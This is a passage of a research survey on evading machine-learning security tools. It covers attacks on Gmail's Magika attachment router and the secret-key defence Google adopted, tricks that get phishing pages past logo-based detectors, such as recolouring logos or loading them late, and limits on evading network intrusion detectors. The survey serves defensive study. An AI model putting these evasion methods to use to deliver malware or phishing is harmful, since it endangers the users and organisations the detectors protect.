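The researchers report one malicious PDF that got through Gmail. This appears in the same sentence of the study's summary as the 13-byte result, which could lead readers to think that 90% of altered malware would get through.

To get the malicious PDF through Gmail, the researchers had to evade other checks besides Magika. Gmail blocks files whose names mark them as Windows programs, and Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* also lists documents with malicious macros and some password-protected archives. A PDF that kept its .pdf extension seemed to go straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified it. The researchers therefore removed the extension and altered the file to mislead older type-identification tools as well. They had also chosen a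 PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, so that signatures would not stop it. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled.

One file is enough to prove that malware could get past the scanner, but not to estimate how often it would. Removing the extension can also make the file harder to open. The PDF opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to put the extension back. A cautious employee might refuse, and antivirus software on the computer might still catch the file. Still, a company that relied on Gmail alone would have had a malicious document in an employee's inbox, and opening it could have exposed whatever that employee could read.

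### Five defences and the attackers who beat them

Google could easily stop running the public weights, but attackers can also train substitute models. To test this, Nasr and colleagues played the role of an attacker who knows Magika's design and training code and can collect similar training data, but does not have Gmail's weights. They gathered 20 million files for the test.

The simplest defence was to retrain the model. Training involves random choices, so a second run produces different weights. With a limit of 10 changed bytes, attacks worked about 90% of the time against the public weights, but an attack built on one substitute model worked only 35% of the time against the retrained model. The attacker responded by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became nearly as effective as one on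 the real model.

Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Training ten full copies would take about ten weeks on one card, or a week on ten cards, which a criminal group could manage.

Changing the network's architecture helped the defender somewhat more. Attacks developed on substitutes with the published design transferred less well to a network with different layers, and attackers had to alter more bytes. They recovered much of the loss by training substitutes with a variety of designs, although this did not guarantee success against a defender with plenty of computing power.

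The researchers then hid which bytes the private model reads by shifting the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and keeping the positions secret. Attackers who trained substitute models for up to 4,096 guesses at the positions still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They needed less computing when they first sent test files to the target and used its answers to narrow down the positions. Even so, 4,096 complete training runs would occupy one card for 77 years. An attacker could shorten the runs, since Magika is already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data, but the defence did at least make the attack require a lot of computing.

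Adversarial training had a different drawback. The researchers trained a private model on files altered by their own attack, with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes changed. This protected the model only against changes of about that size, and attackers who altered more bytes succeeded almost every time. Training on 10-byte changes also lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

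A two-point loss of accuracy across 100 billion attachments would mean 2 billion more errors. The true figure for Gmail would differ, because the test set contained equal numbers of every file type and real mail does not. The errors would weaken security as well as inconvenience users, because more ordinary malware would go to the wrong scanner, including malware from attackers who had never heard of Magika. The researchers did not pursue this defence further.

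Similarity unpairing, a method from earlier work by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, alters the public model instead of the private one. A transfer attack works because two models respond alike to the same small changes, so the defender trains the public model to respond differently. The training minimises

L = L_type + λ · C

where L_type is the error in naming file types, C is the similarity between the two models' gradients, and λ sets how much weight the similarity gets. The public model stayed accurate, and attacks built on it alone worked less well. But the researchers assumed that attackers would know about the method and could train more models in the same way. With enough of them, the attack again needed far fewer bytes.

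### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence Google adopted combines hidden preprocessing with an idea from cryptography. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, putting each block through repeated rounds. In a standard round, the cipher replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves bytes within the block, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with part of a secret key. Changing one byte of a round's input alters four bytes of its output.

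Gmail's version applies a single round to the 96 blocks (1,536 bytes) that the router reads. The router is trained and used only on scrambled files. An attacker can train substitutes with other keys, but their training data is scrambled differently. A change that pushes all the substitutes toward classifying a file as plain text may therefore have no effect on the model that uses Gmail's key. There are also vastly more possible keys than ways to shift three segments, so guessing the key is impractical.

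The network can still learn because identical blocks produce identical results under the same key. The standard opening of a PDF, for example, always becomes the same new pattern. Cryptographers usually regard this repetition as a flaw because it reveals patterns in the data, but here the model depends on it. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made each block depend on the one before, and extra rounds also reduced it. One round reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than a microsecond per file.

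Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 substitutes using different keys. Training them all as fully as the original would take one graphics card almost ten years. The attack succeeded 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. The researchers suspect some of those successes were ordinary model errors, because changing many bytes at random also fools the model sometimes.

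The 20% figure is less reassuring given the researchers' own findings about blind spots. If most formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes, a malware author need not stop at 50. The researchers admit that counting bytes does not capture an attacker's real effort. They also acknowledge that someone with full access to Gmail's systems could still defeat the defence, and that attacks built on unrelated models might also work against it.

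The experiment also leaves out attackers who test Gmail directly instead of using substitute models. Anyone can open an account and mail attachments to it. The researchers found that attacking the target model directly worked better than transfer, and they acknowledge that a large enough search could get past the defence. According to the NIST document described earlier, recent attacks typically use fewer than 1,000 queries. Gmail would be a harder target than most, because the sender learns only whether the message arrived, and Google could notice an account that mails itself hundreds of variants of one file. Nasr and colleagues do not report how many attempts it would take.

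Many defences that transform the input collapsed once attackers took the transformation into account, according to *DRIFT* (2025), a study of image classifiers. In its own tests, accuracy under attack fell below 10% for two such defences, on two of the models. Many of the defeated transformations were public, or random in ways that attackers could average out. Gmail's is fixed and secret, so it should last longer as long as the key doesn't leak. A single round would be insecure as ordinary encryption, because someone who saw both a file and its scrambled version could work out the key, but Gmail never shows anyone the scrambled version.

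Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work there. Outsiders cannot check this because only Google has the key and the private weights. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) still lists Gmail and Google Drive among the services that use Magika.

### Is the router still the weakest link?

Nasr and colleagues aim to make the router strong enough that "it is no longer the weakest link", so an attacker would do better to try something else. This is a lower standard than solving the problem of adversarial examples, which they do not claim to have done.

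Whether 20% meets that standard depends on the specialist scanners. If misrouted malware always gets through, the overall miss rate is r + (1 − r)m, where r is the share of malicious files that fool the router and m is the share of the rest that the correct scanner misses.

| Share that fools the router | Overall misses if the scanner misses 1% | Overall misses if the scanner misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
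| 90% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 30.7% |

A router that fails 20% of the time is by far the weakest link if the scanner misses only 1% of the malware that reaches it, but not if the scanner misses 30%. Nasr and colleagues do not report the scanners' miss rates under attack, so their standard is hard for outsiders to check. *Mutate to Bypass*, the 2026 test of seven endpoint products, found evasion rates from about 19% to 88%, so 30% is plausible for a scanner under attack. The calculation is too pessimistic about Gmail in one respect, because some misrouted files would fail its other checks. *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a Google presentation, describes several scanners whose results feed a common decision, with a sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious files) as an extra check.

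Attackers also have easier ways past a file-type check. One is to use a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once, such as an image that is also a program. A scanner that recognises only the image never examines the program. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched public threat reports and found 30 polyglots and 15 attacks that used them, including one by the North Korean group Lazarus. They also cite an earlier test in which four leading commercial products detected none of 199 malicious polyglots. They blame the file-type check but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

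*MalDoc in PDF* (2023), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a July 2023 attack using a file that had the structure of a PDF but opened in Word and could run a macro. JPCERT/CC found that this technique got past detection. The attack required no gradients, which fits some security researchers' argument that real attackers do not compute them.

Attackers can also get malware past the scanner by malforming the email itself. An email with attachments consists of several encoded parts, and the mail filter and the recipient's mail program may divide a malformed message differently. Chen (2026), in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, warns that the filter can then fail to scan an attachment that the recipient still sees. A secret key in the router does not prevent this if the router never receives the attachment. *Inbox Invasion*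 (2025), a conference talk, presented a systematic way to search for such mismatches and applied it to 16 mail filters, including Gmail's.

A key also does not help with content that the router receives but does not read. Lagadec (2025), in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, placed more than 1,000 malicious scripts in files so that each script lay outside the parts Magika examines. The public model labelled every file as text, which Lagadec attributes to Magika's core design. He did not test Gmail's private version, which may read different parts of the file, but scrambling the bytes that a model reads gives it no information about the bytes it skips.

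He proposes checking a file's extension as well as its contents, because most operating systems use the extension to decide which program opens the file. The Gmail experiment supports him. Gmail uses a rule far simpler than a neural network to send any file named .pdf to its PDF scanner. This forced the researchers to remove the extension, which made their attack less practical.

The weakest-link standard is a sensible way for Google's engineers to decide what to fix next, but a poor guide for an organisation deciding how far to trust Gmail with its incoming mail. A router can meet the standard merely because the other routes are worse. The organisation needs to know how often malware gets through by any route, which the 20% figure does not measure.

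### Publishing the model

Nasr and colleagues conclude that publishing Magika may make attacks easier but also lets researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Their results give a rough estimate of how much publication helps attackers. By changing 10 bytes, an attacker fooled the model about 90% of the time with the exact weights and 35% of the time with one retrained substitute. Publishing the weights saves attackers from training substitutes, which takes considerable but not prohibitive resources. The published design and training code also made the substitutes better.

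Magika's benefits are easier to see outside Gmail. By November 2025 it had more than a million downloads a month, according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), and VirusTotal uses it to help analyse malware. More accurate file-type identification makes these users somewhat safer from ordinary threats.

The argument that openness allows outside scrutiny is weaker here than it looks, because most of the researchers worked at Google, had help from Magika's developers, and could have done much the same study on a private model. Lagadec had no such access, so his finding is better evidence for openness. Nasr and colleagues offered their attack code only to universities on request, so they evidently did not think that everything should be public.

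Complete secrecy would not have been safe either. Cylance never published its model, but Skylight Cyber extracted what it needed from the installed product. Gmail has an advantage because its models run on Google's servers, so an attacker can only send files and watch what happens. Google can therefore publish a useful model while running a different one. It can also publish its method of defence, as it has done, because the protection depends on the key staying secret.

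Other users of Magika do not get that protection automatically. An organisation that installs the public version in its own mail filter runs weights that any attacker can download. To copy Google's defence, it would have to train its own model with its own key. Training takes only about a week on one card, but it requires millions of labelled files. Google cannot share its own collection, but it offers to help others gather a similar one.

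## Phishing pages that slip past image-based detectors

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank, mail provider or other well-known service to steal visitors' passwords. An intruder with a stolen password can open whatever its owner can, without using malware that an antivirus program or mail scanner might catch. Some detectors try to recognise these pages by their appearance. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested six of them on 312,355 real phishing pages that imitated brands the detectors knew. On average, the detectors missed 38.62% of the pages. Many of the missed pages had only simple changes, such as an old logo, a new background colour or no logo.

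### Recognising a fake by its logo

Browsers have long relied on blocklists of known phishing addresses. Like antivirus signatures, these miss a new threat until somebody reports it. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which 75% of victims reached a phishing page before a blocklist covered it.

Image-based detectors can catch a page that nobody has reported. A page that looks like PayPal's but sits at an address PayPal doesn't own is almost certainly a fake. Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026), in *I can't recognize (yet)*, describe how PhishIntention, a detector that academic researchers published in 2022, checks for this:

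1. It opens the page and takes a screenshot about two seconds later.
2. A neural network finds the logo in the screenshot.
3. A second network turns the logo into a list of numbers, and the detector compares that list with the lists for stored logos of 277 well-known brands.
4. If the logo matches a brand, the detector checks whether the page's address belongs to that brand. If it doesn't, the detector flags the page.

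The comparison in the third step uses cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the list for the logo on the page and b is the list for a stored logo. The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. Ji and colleagues counted a result of 0.83 or higher as a match.

Phishpedia compares the logo on a page with stored logos. PhishIntention, published a year later, has the same basic design but also reads any text in the logo and checks whether the page asks for login details. Other detectors, such as VisualPhishNet, compare the whole screenshot with stored ones.

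Most web pages match no stored brand, so a detector of this kind has to treat an unmatched page as harmless. A phisher therefore only has to stop the detector from recognising a brand that people still recognise. This is easier than evading Cylance, where Skylight Cyber had to find text that the network associated with safe programs.

### Results on 451,514 phishing pages

Ji and colleagues started from 15.7 million addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of the pages. They removed error pages, grouped pages that looked alike, and kept at most 1,000 from each group so that a few large campaigns would not dominate. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands, and 312,355 of these pages imitated the 110 brands on the detectors' lists. For harmless pages, they used 2,500 archived snapshots of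 100 popular websites.

The study tested all the detectors with the same brand list, then tested them again after adding logos and screenshots from 2016 to 2023. The longer list lowered the average miss rate on known brands from 38.62% to 33.8%. The table shows the results with the longer list.

| Detector | Caught, known brands | Caught, all pages | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.22% | 52.68% | 0% |
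| Phishpedia | 87.97% | 70.47% | 16.24% |
| Involution | 84.77% | 66.67% | 3.96% |
| PhishZoo | 86.36% | 86.28% | 93.92% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.58% | 41.33% | 13.52% |
| EMD | 31.34% | 30.28% | 26.36% |

The detectors differ widely, and one distorts the averages. PhishZoo, which dates from 2011, flagged nearly every harmless page, so its high detection rate means very little. Without it, the average miss rate on known brands with the original list would be about 42%. A seventh detector, DynaPhish, looks brands up with Google Search, which made it too expensive to run on every page. On a sample of 4,190 pages, it caught 22.03% and flagged no harmless ones.

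PhishIntention misses more phishing pages than Phishpedia but raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose an organisation's staff open 100,000 pages a day, 20 of them phishing pages. At the rates in the table, Phishpedia would catch about 14 of the 20 and raise about 16,000 false warnings, so staff would soon stop reading its warnings. PhishIntention would catch about 11 and raise no false warnings. The organisation could reduce Phishpedia's false warnings by exempting popular sites, but the problem would remain on less popular sites.

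PhishIntention gets its low false alarm rate largely by ignoring pages that don't ask for login details. Of the 4,190 sampled phishing pages, 2,155 had no such request that the detector could use. Some phishers instead show a QR code that takes the victim elsewhere. Involution, a general image-recognition model not designed for phishing, offers a compromise. Its detection rate was 14 percentage points higher than PhishIntention's, and it raised about a quarter as many false alarms as Phishpedia.

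PhishIntention's 0% false-alarm rate also needs some caution. Even if all 2,500 harmless snapshots were independent, the true rate could be up to about 0.12%, or 120 false warnings a day in the example. They were not independent, since each site appeared 25 times. When Ji and colleagues tested the genuine pages of the 110 listed brands, PhishIntention flagged three because its list lacked some of the brands' own addresses.

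These are research systems, and companies' products differ from them. Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely companies use the approach. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) write in *PhishLang* that vendors rarely deploy screenshot-based detectors at scale because these detectors need so much memory and computing power, while Yuan, Rado and colleagues point to security companies that already use them.

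### What the missed pages looked like

Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 missed pages for each of the six detectors by hand. The table gives the most common findings for the three most useful logo-based detectors, as a share of the 1,000 pages examined for each.

| What the reviewers found | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo looked right, and the detector located it | 37.7% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
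| Logo looked right, but the detector located the wrong area | 6.8% | 1.9% | 17.3% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| New colours or a new background behind the logo | 7.8% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Logo combined with others | 6.3% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Logo removed | 4.4% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| Text added to the image | 3.6% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The remaining pages had other simple changes, such as a pop-up covering the page, a moved logo or a name in capital letters. One real phishing page replaced Facebook's usual lower-case logo with "FACEBOOK".

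Some of these may be accidents, although Ji and colleagues describe them as attackers' strategies. A phisher who reuses a page built years ago will show an outdated logo without meaning to fool a detector. This is a form of concept drift, and updating the brand list serves the same purpose as retraining other tools. Phishpedia improved from 74.46% to 87.97% on known brands when its list grew. PhishIntention barely changed, because most of its misses had other causes. Of its 377 missed pages with a correctly located, genuine-looking logo, 349 failed another check, such as the requirement for a login form.

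Most pages that escaped detection on similarity alone scored just below the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be tuning logos to stay there, and they analysed one Facebook logo whose alterations seemed to be where they would affect the model most. This is weak evidence of tuning, because the reviewers had already selected logos that looked right to a person, and such logos would tend to score close to a match even without tuning.

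In a separate experiment comparing the tricks directly, Ji and colleagues took genuine pages from the 110 brands, changed only the logo, and paired the altered pages with lookalike addresses such as "faceb00k.com". They also tried five methods of calculating pixel changes too small for people to notice.

| Change to the logo | Caught by PhishIntention | Caught by Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 67.7% |
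| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Recoloured | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Letter case changed | 11.1% | 35.6% |
| Resized | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| Calculated pixel changes | 21.0% | 58.8% |

Recolouring a logo weakened the detector far more than the calculated changes did. The comparison is slightly unfair because Ji and colleagues built the calculated changes against other models. As with Gmail's router, a direct attack would probably work better. But anyone can recolour a logo without having a copy of the detector or knowing how it works.

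### Loading the logo late

Yuan, Rado and colleagues attacked the first step of the process, the screenshot. If the logo appears only after the detector has taken its screenshot, the detector compares a blank space with its list, finds no match and passes the page. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector or its output, only a rough idea of when it takes the screenshot. Of the 24 research papers they reviewed, only three gave that time, all at about two seconds.

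Researchers tested two kinds of delay, one that reveals an image gradually from top to bottom and one that starts with a blurred version and sharpens it. PhishIntention and Phishpedia detected all 24 test pages in their original form, but none when no more than the top quarter of the logo had appeared. PhishLLM, a newer detector that uses a language model to identify the brand, caught about 30% of those pages. Blurring was less effective because large logos stayed legible, and PhishIntention missed at most 62% of the blurred pages. VisualPhishNet, which looks at the whole screenshot, was unaffected by changes to the logo alone, but it missed half the pages when the attack combined both methods.

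The detection rate started at 100% because Yuan, Rado and colleagues kept only pages that PhishIntention already recognised. It recognised 125 of the 991 recent phishing pages they began with. The others imitated brands outside its list or were too new for it. They then dropped 101 of the 125 because the saved copies did not display properly. With only 24 pages left, zero detections is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 12%. A larger test would probably give a similar result because the mechanism is simple, provided the detector still takes its screenshot at the wrong moment.

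They also argue that ordinary slow loading could defeat these detectors, citing an average loading time of 7.2 seconds from a study of Hungarian government websites. But they measured about one second for popular brands, so ordinary delays probably matter less than deliberate ones.

A detector that waited longer would check fewer pages, and attackers could lengthen the delay. Yuan, Rado and colleagues built a browser extension that takes a screenshot every second and warns the user if a logo appears late. It caught 23 of the 24 pages. They did not measure false alarms, which could be frequent because many legitimate pages change after they load.

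### The 14% figure for Chrome

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh write that Google's in-browser phishing detector catches only 14% of real threats. The figure comes from Pourmohamad and colleagues, who studied the detector in versions of Chrome from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing sites.

The detector runs on the user's computer. One model scores the page's address, structure and wording, and a newer one scores its appearance. If either score passes a threshold, Chrome warns the user and reports the page to Google, whose servers decide whether to add it to the blocklist that Chrome, Firefox and Safari share. The 14% figure therefore applies to only one layer of Chrome's protection. Among test sites that did not hide from Google's crawlers, the blocklist covered 10% within an hour and 51% within seven days in April 2023.

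Pourmohamad and colleagues also found that, like PhishIntention, the detector consistently failed to block phishing pages without a login form. Pages with too many elements could escape it too, because the detector stops collecting some of its information after half a second.

The figure is getting old, since the study's last tests date from April 2023. Google accepted the findings in 2021 and added the appearance model afterwards. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh later tested the in-browser detector alone on 500 pages they built, and it caught 15.4%. Chrome's optional Enhanced mode, which also consults Google's servers, caught about 44% as soon as the pages went up. Four-fifths of the pages used deliberate evasion techniques, so the test was harder than everyday browsing, and the pages were too new for blocklists to help. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh were promoting their own detector, which caught 91.4%,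 but their result for Google's in-browser detector agrees closely with the earlier one.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

None of the tricks in the missed pages required any mathematics. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this is typical, and that criminals use low-effort methods that have worked for decades, while academic attacks mostly rely on gradients. The argument grew out of a 2022 seminar where researchers discussed a survey of people who build machine-learning systems. When asked whether they protect those systems against such attacks, practitioners replied, "Why do so?" Industry participants at the seminar added that "real attackers guess".

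Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to compare pages by appearance. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. These had alterations such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds, and showed no sign that the attackers had calculated gradients.

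Apruzzese and colleagues also draw on the phishing track of the 2021 evasion contest, in which teams had to get pages past detectors they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers who measure an attacker's effort only in queries leave out the attacker's time. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending models that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

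They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which works in stages like Gmail's attachment scanning. The early layers, of four in total, block mass attempts before deep learning is used. Senders get no immediate verdict, which makes it hard for them to learn from failures.

The evidence that attackers use simple methods is strong, but the evidence that none of them use gradients is much weaker because of how the company's pages were selected. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of the same type. It blocks a page when it is confident that the page is phishing, passes it when its confidence is low, and sends the cases in between to human analysts. The analysts therefore see pages that have only partly evaded the detector. A page carefully optimised against the model would get a low score, pass as harmless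 and never reach them. Even if one did, analysts looking at a screenshot could not see pixel changes designed to be invisible.

The contest has a similar limitation. Contestants had no access to the models' internals, so they could have used gradients only by building a substitute model. Their success shows that expertise was enough, but not that computing gradients would have worked less well. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their poster, writing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Later writers tend to leave out this caveat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for instance, uses the lack of evidence to help justify having no special defence against such attacks.

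### Whether people notice

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to convince a person, so the detectors' failures would matter less if altered logos and odd backgrounds made visitors suspicious.

Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised the poorly made ones. The test was realistic, but it included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it could not show whether the alterations themselves made a page easier to recognise.

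Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether people judge ordinary phishing pages differently from pages altered to beat a detector. Each of the 470 participants viewed screenshots of 15 pages, seven of them genuine, and rated how legitimate they seemed. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The others saw altered ones, some from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had published and some that the researchers had made themselves.

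| Type of page | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing page | 51% |
| Real page that evaded a company's detector | 63% |
| Made in the lab: spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Made in the lab: password shown as typed | 56% |
| Made in the lab: small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Made in the lab: background image added | 50% |

Participants who explained why they thought a page was fake mentioned its text far more often than its images (38% versus 9%). All four laboratory alterations fooled the detector, but three made no statistically significant difference to participants' judgments. The detector read the page's code, so the experiment does not show that the same alterations would fool an image-based one. Participants did slightly worse on brands whose sites they visited often, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

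The real evasive pages were easier to spot than ordinary ones, so disguise has a price for the attacker. Whether it is worth paying depends on the detector. If the detector stops a share d of ordinary phishing pages, and 49% of visitors fall for those that remain, an ordinary page succeeds with probability

(1 − d) × 0.49

If a disguised page always evades the detector but fools only 37% of visitors, its overall success rate is 37%. Disguise helps the attacker when the detector catches more than about 24% of undisguised pages. Against Phishpedia, which catches 70%, it raises the success rate from about 15% to 37%. Against a detector that catches 14%, an undisguised page would succeed more often. This assumes that visitors behave like the participants, who knew they were looking for phishing and so were probably more careful than usual. Less careful visitors would make both kinds of page more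 successful.

Late loading may raise even less suspicion among users. In a study of 247 people by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, participants rated 72% of videos of slow-loading phishing pages as trustworthy, even after a warning that phishers tamper with loading. They began to notice delays at around four seconds, well after a detector that takes its screenshot at two seconds would have captured the page. The 72% is probably too high, because the question described each page as belonging to a "well-known website", which hinted that it was genuine.

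### Cheap attacks and unreliable tools

Apruzzese and colleagues are right that defenders should deal with common attacks first. An organisation choosing a phishing detector should ask how it copes with recoloured logos, missing login forms and slow pages before asking about invisible pixel changes. The argument also supports defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since most attackers seem to have limited knowledge. Ji and colleagues recommend several measures consistent with this approach, including reading the text in logos, training on altered logos and combining evidence from several parts of the page.

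But the absence of gradients in these attacks also counts against the tools' reliability. An attacker who can beat a detector by changing a background has no need to calculate gradients, so their absence is better evidence that evasion is easy than that the models are strong. Attackers could turn to gradients if defenders blocked the simple methods. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that the effort lies in building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, rather than in the calculation. Gradients also worked against Gmail's attachment router, and Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker could use random trial and error instead.

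Unlike the documents behind them, passwords can be protected by software that does not need to recognise a fake page. A password manager fills in a saved password only at the address where the user saved it. It performs only the last of PhishIntention's four steps, so the page's appearance and the timing of its logo do not matter. Users can still copy the password into a phishing page by hand, but a passkey or another login method that works only at the correct address prevents this.

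## Network intrusion detection and the case that evasion is impractical

An intruder who steals a password or gets malware past the mail scanner still has to send traffic across the organisation's network to find confidential files and copy them out. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors that traffic and alerts staff to apparent attacks. Researchers have published many ways of fooling the machine-learning models in these systems, some with success rates above 90%. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that most would fail outside a laboratory. Its case is strong for a detector that only raises alerts, but weaker for one that blocks traffic automatically, because the attacker can learn what the detector decided from whether the traffic gets through.

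### Signatures, anomalies and flows

Signature-based intrusion detection compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as signature-based antivirus. Anomaly-based detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks but also flags unusual but harmless behaviour.

Some machine-learning detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless traffic. Others, such as autoencoders, learn only from harmless traffic. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, and the system treats a connection as abnormal when the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of the two approaches. The best model trained on labels caught 95%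 of known attacks with 1% false positives, but such models did much worse on attacks missing from their training data. Models trained without labels did about equally well on both kinds of attack.

Most machine-learning intrusion detectors analyze statistics about network traffic rather than its contents, which are often encrypted. Software groups the packets exchanged between two programs into a flow and calculates features such as the number of packets, their average length, the gaps between them and the bytes sent per second. The model scores each flow using these features. A typical research dataset has about 80 per flow.

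### The attack tree

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published since 2022 and arranged what an attacker would need as a tree. The attacker's goal is at the top, and below it are the conditions for reaching it, some of them alternatives and some needed together. They marked each condition that an outsider would struggle to meet.

One branch of the tree covers attacks that alter the model's input numbers directly. An outsider can't do this, because the numbers exist only inside the organisation's monitoring system. Most published research on evading these detectors nevertheless uses this kind of attack.

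The other branch covers attacks that alter the packets themselves. Outsiders do control the packets they send, but they face several further obstacles:

- They don't know which features the detector uses or how it processes them. Someone attacking an image classifier at least knows that it reads pixels.
- They can't see the verdict, because alerts go to the organisation's administrators.
- The altered packets must still be valid, since the receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers.
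- The traffic must still do harm. Rewriting a malicious database command to look innocent will probably stop it working.

Some researchers get around the problem of hidden verdicts by assuming that the attacker already controls the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker would not need gradients, because trial and error would be enough. They also doubt that outsiders could learn the internals of even a commercial detector, because every customer configures it differently. This second argument is less convincing, since Skylight Cyber worked out Cylance's scoring from an installed copy, and a determined attacker could study a network product the same way.

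### What an attacker can change

Suppose an attacker on the internet is guessing passwords on a company's login server. In one connection, the attacker sends ten 100-byte packets one second apart, for a total of 1,000 bytes over 9 seconds, or about 111 bytes per second. The detector associates small packets with password guessing, so the attacker pads each packet to 200 bytes. This doubles the rate to 222 bytes per second, which may itself look suspicious. Waiting two seconds between packets brings the rate back to 111, but the connection now lasts 18 seconds. Packet size, byte rate and duration are correlated, so the attacker can't set each one independently.

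The attacker can't freely change other features. The connection uses TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, so its protocol number is 6. The small numerical changes used in attacks on images might turn this into 6.3, but no such protocol exists. The connection also needs a SYN flag to open, so the count of SYN flags can't fall to zero. The receiver controls the number, size and timing of the replies, so the attacker can't choose how the login server rejects a password.

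These limits leave fewer features to manipulate, and elShehaby and Matrawy call them a natural line of defence. Defenders can strengthen it by choosing features that are hard to change, as the two researchers proposed in earlier work. But the receiver's replies protect much less against data theft, because the attacker controls both ends of the connection when malware sends stolen files to the attacker's server.

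### Retraining the detector every day

Many detectors are retrained regularly, and gradient-based attacks depend on the model's current state. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether retraining alone would disrupt such attacks. They assumed a strong attacker, with full knowledge of the model and the power to alter its features directly.

The researchers used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated network traffic that two Canadian institutions produced in 2018. After cleaning the data, they selected 50 features and built three detectors: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network (common in image recognition) and a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much as the early spam filters did. They retrained each detector daily on a random sample of all the data so far, because a model trained only on new data tends to lose what it learned before. The retraining data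 contained no examples altered to evade detection.

The attacker calculated changes against one day's model, using three standard methods. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error, while the other two take many small steps. The researchers then tested the changes on that model and on its versions after one and two retrainings. The table shows the results for projected gradient descent, one of the two multi-step methods. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then the detection rate.

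| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7%, 100% | 75.0%, 50.1% | 94.6%, 89.6% | 92.9%, 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7%, 100% | 58.4%, 92.0% | 93.0%, 96.9% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8%, 100% | 15.0%, 0% | 99.8%, 100% | 99.8%, 100% |

The other two methods gave a similar picture. Accuracy after one retraining was at least 93% in all nine combinations of detector and attack.

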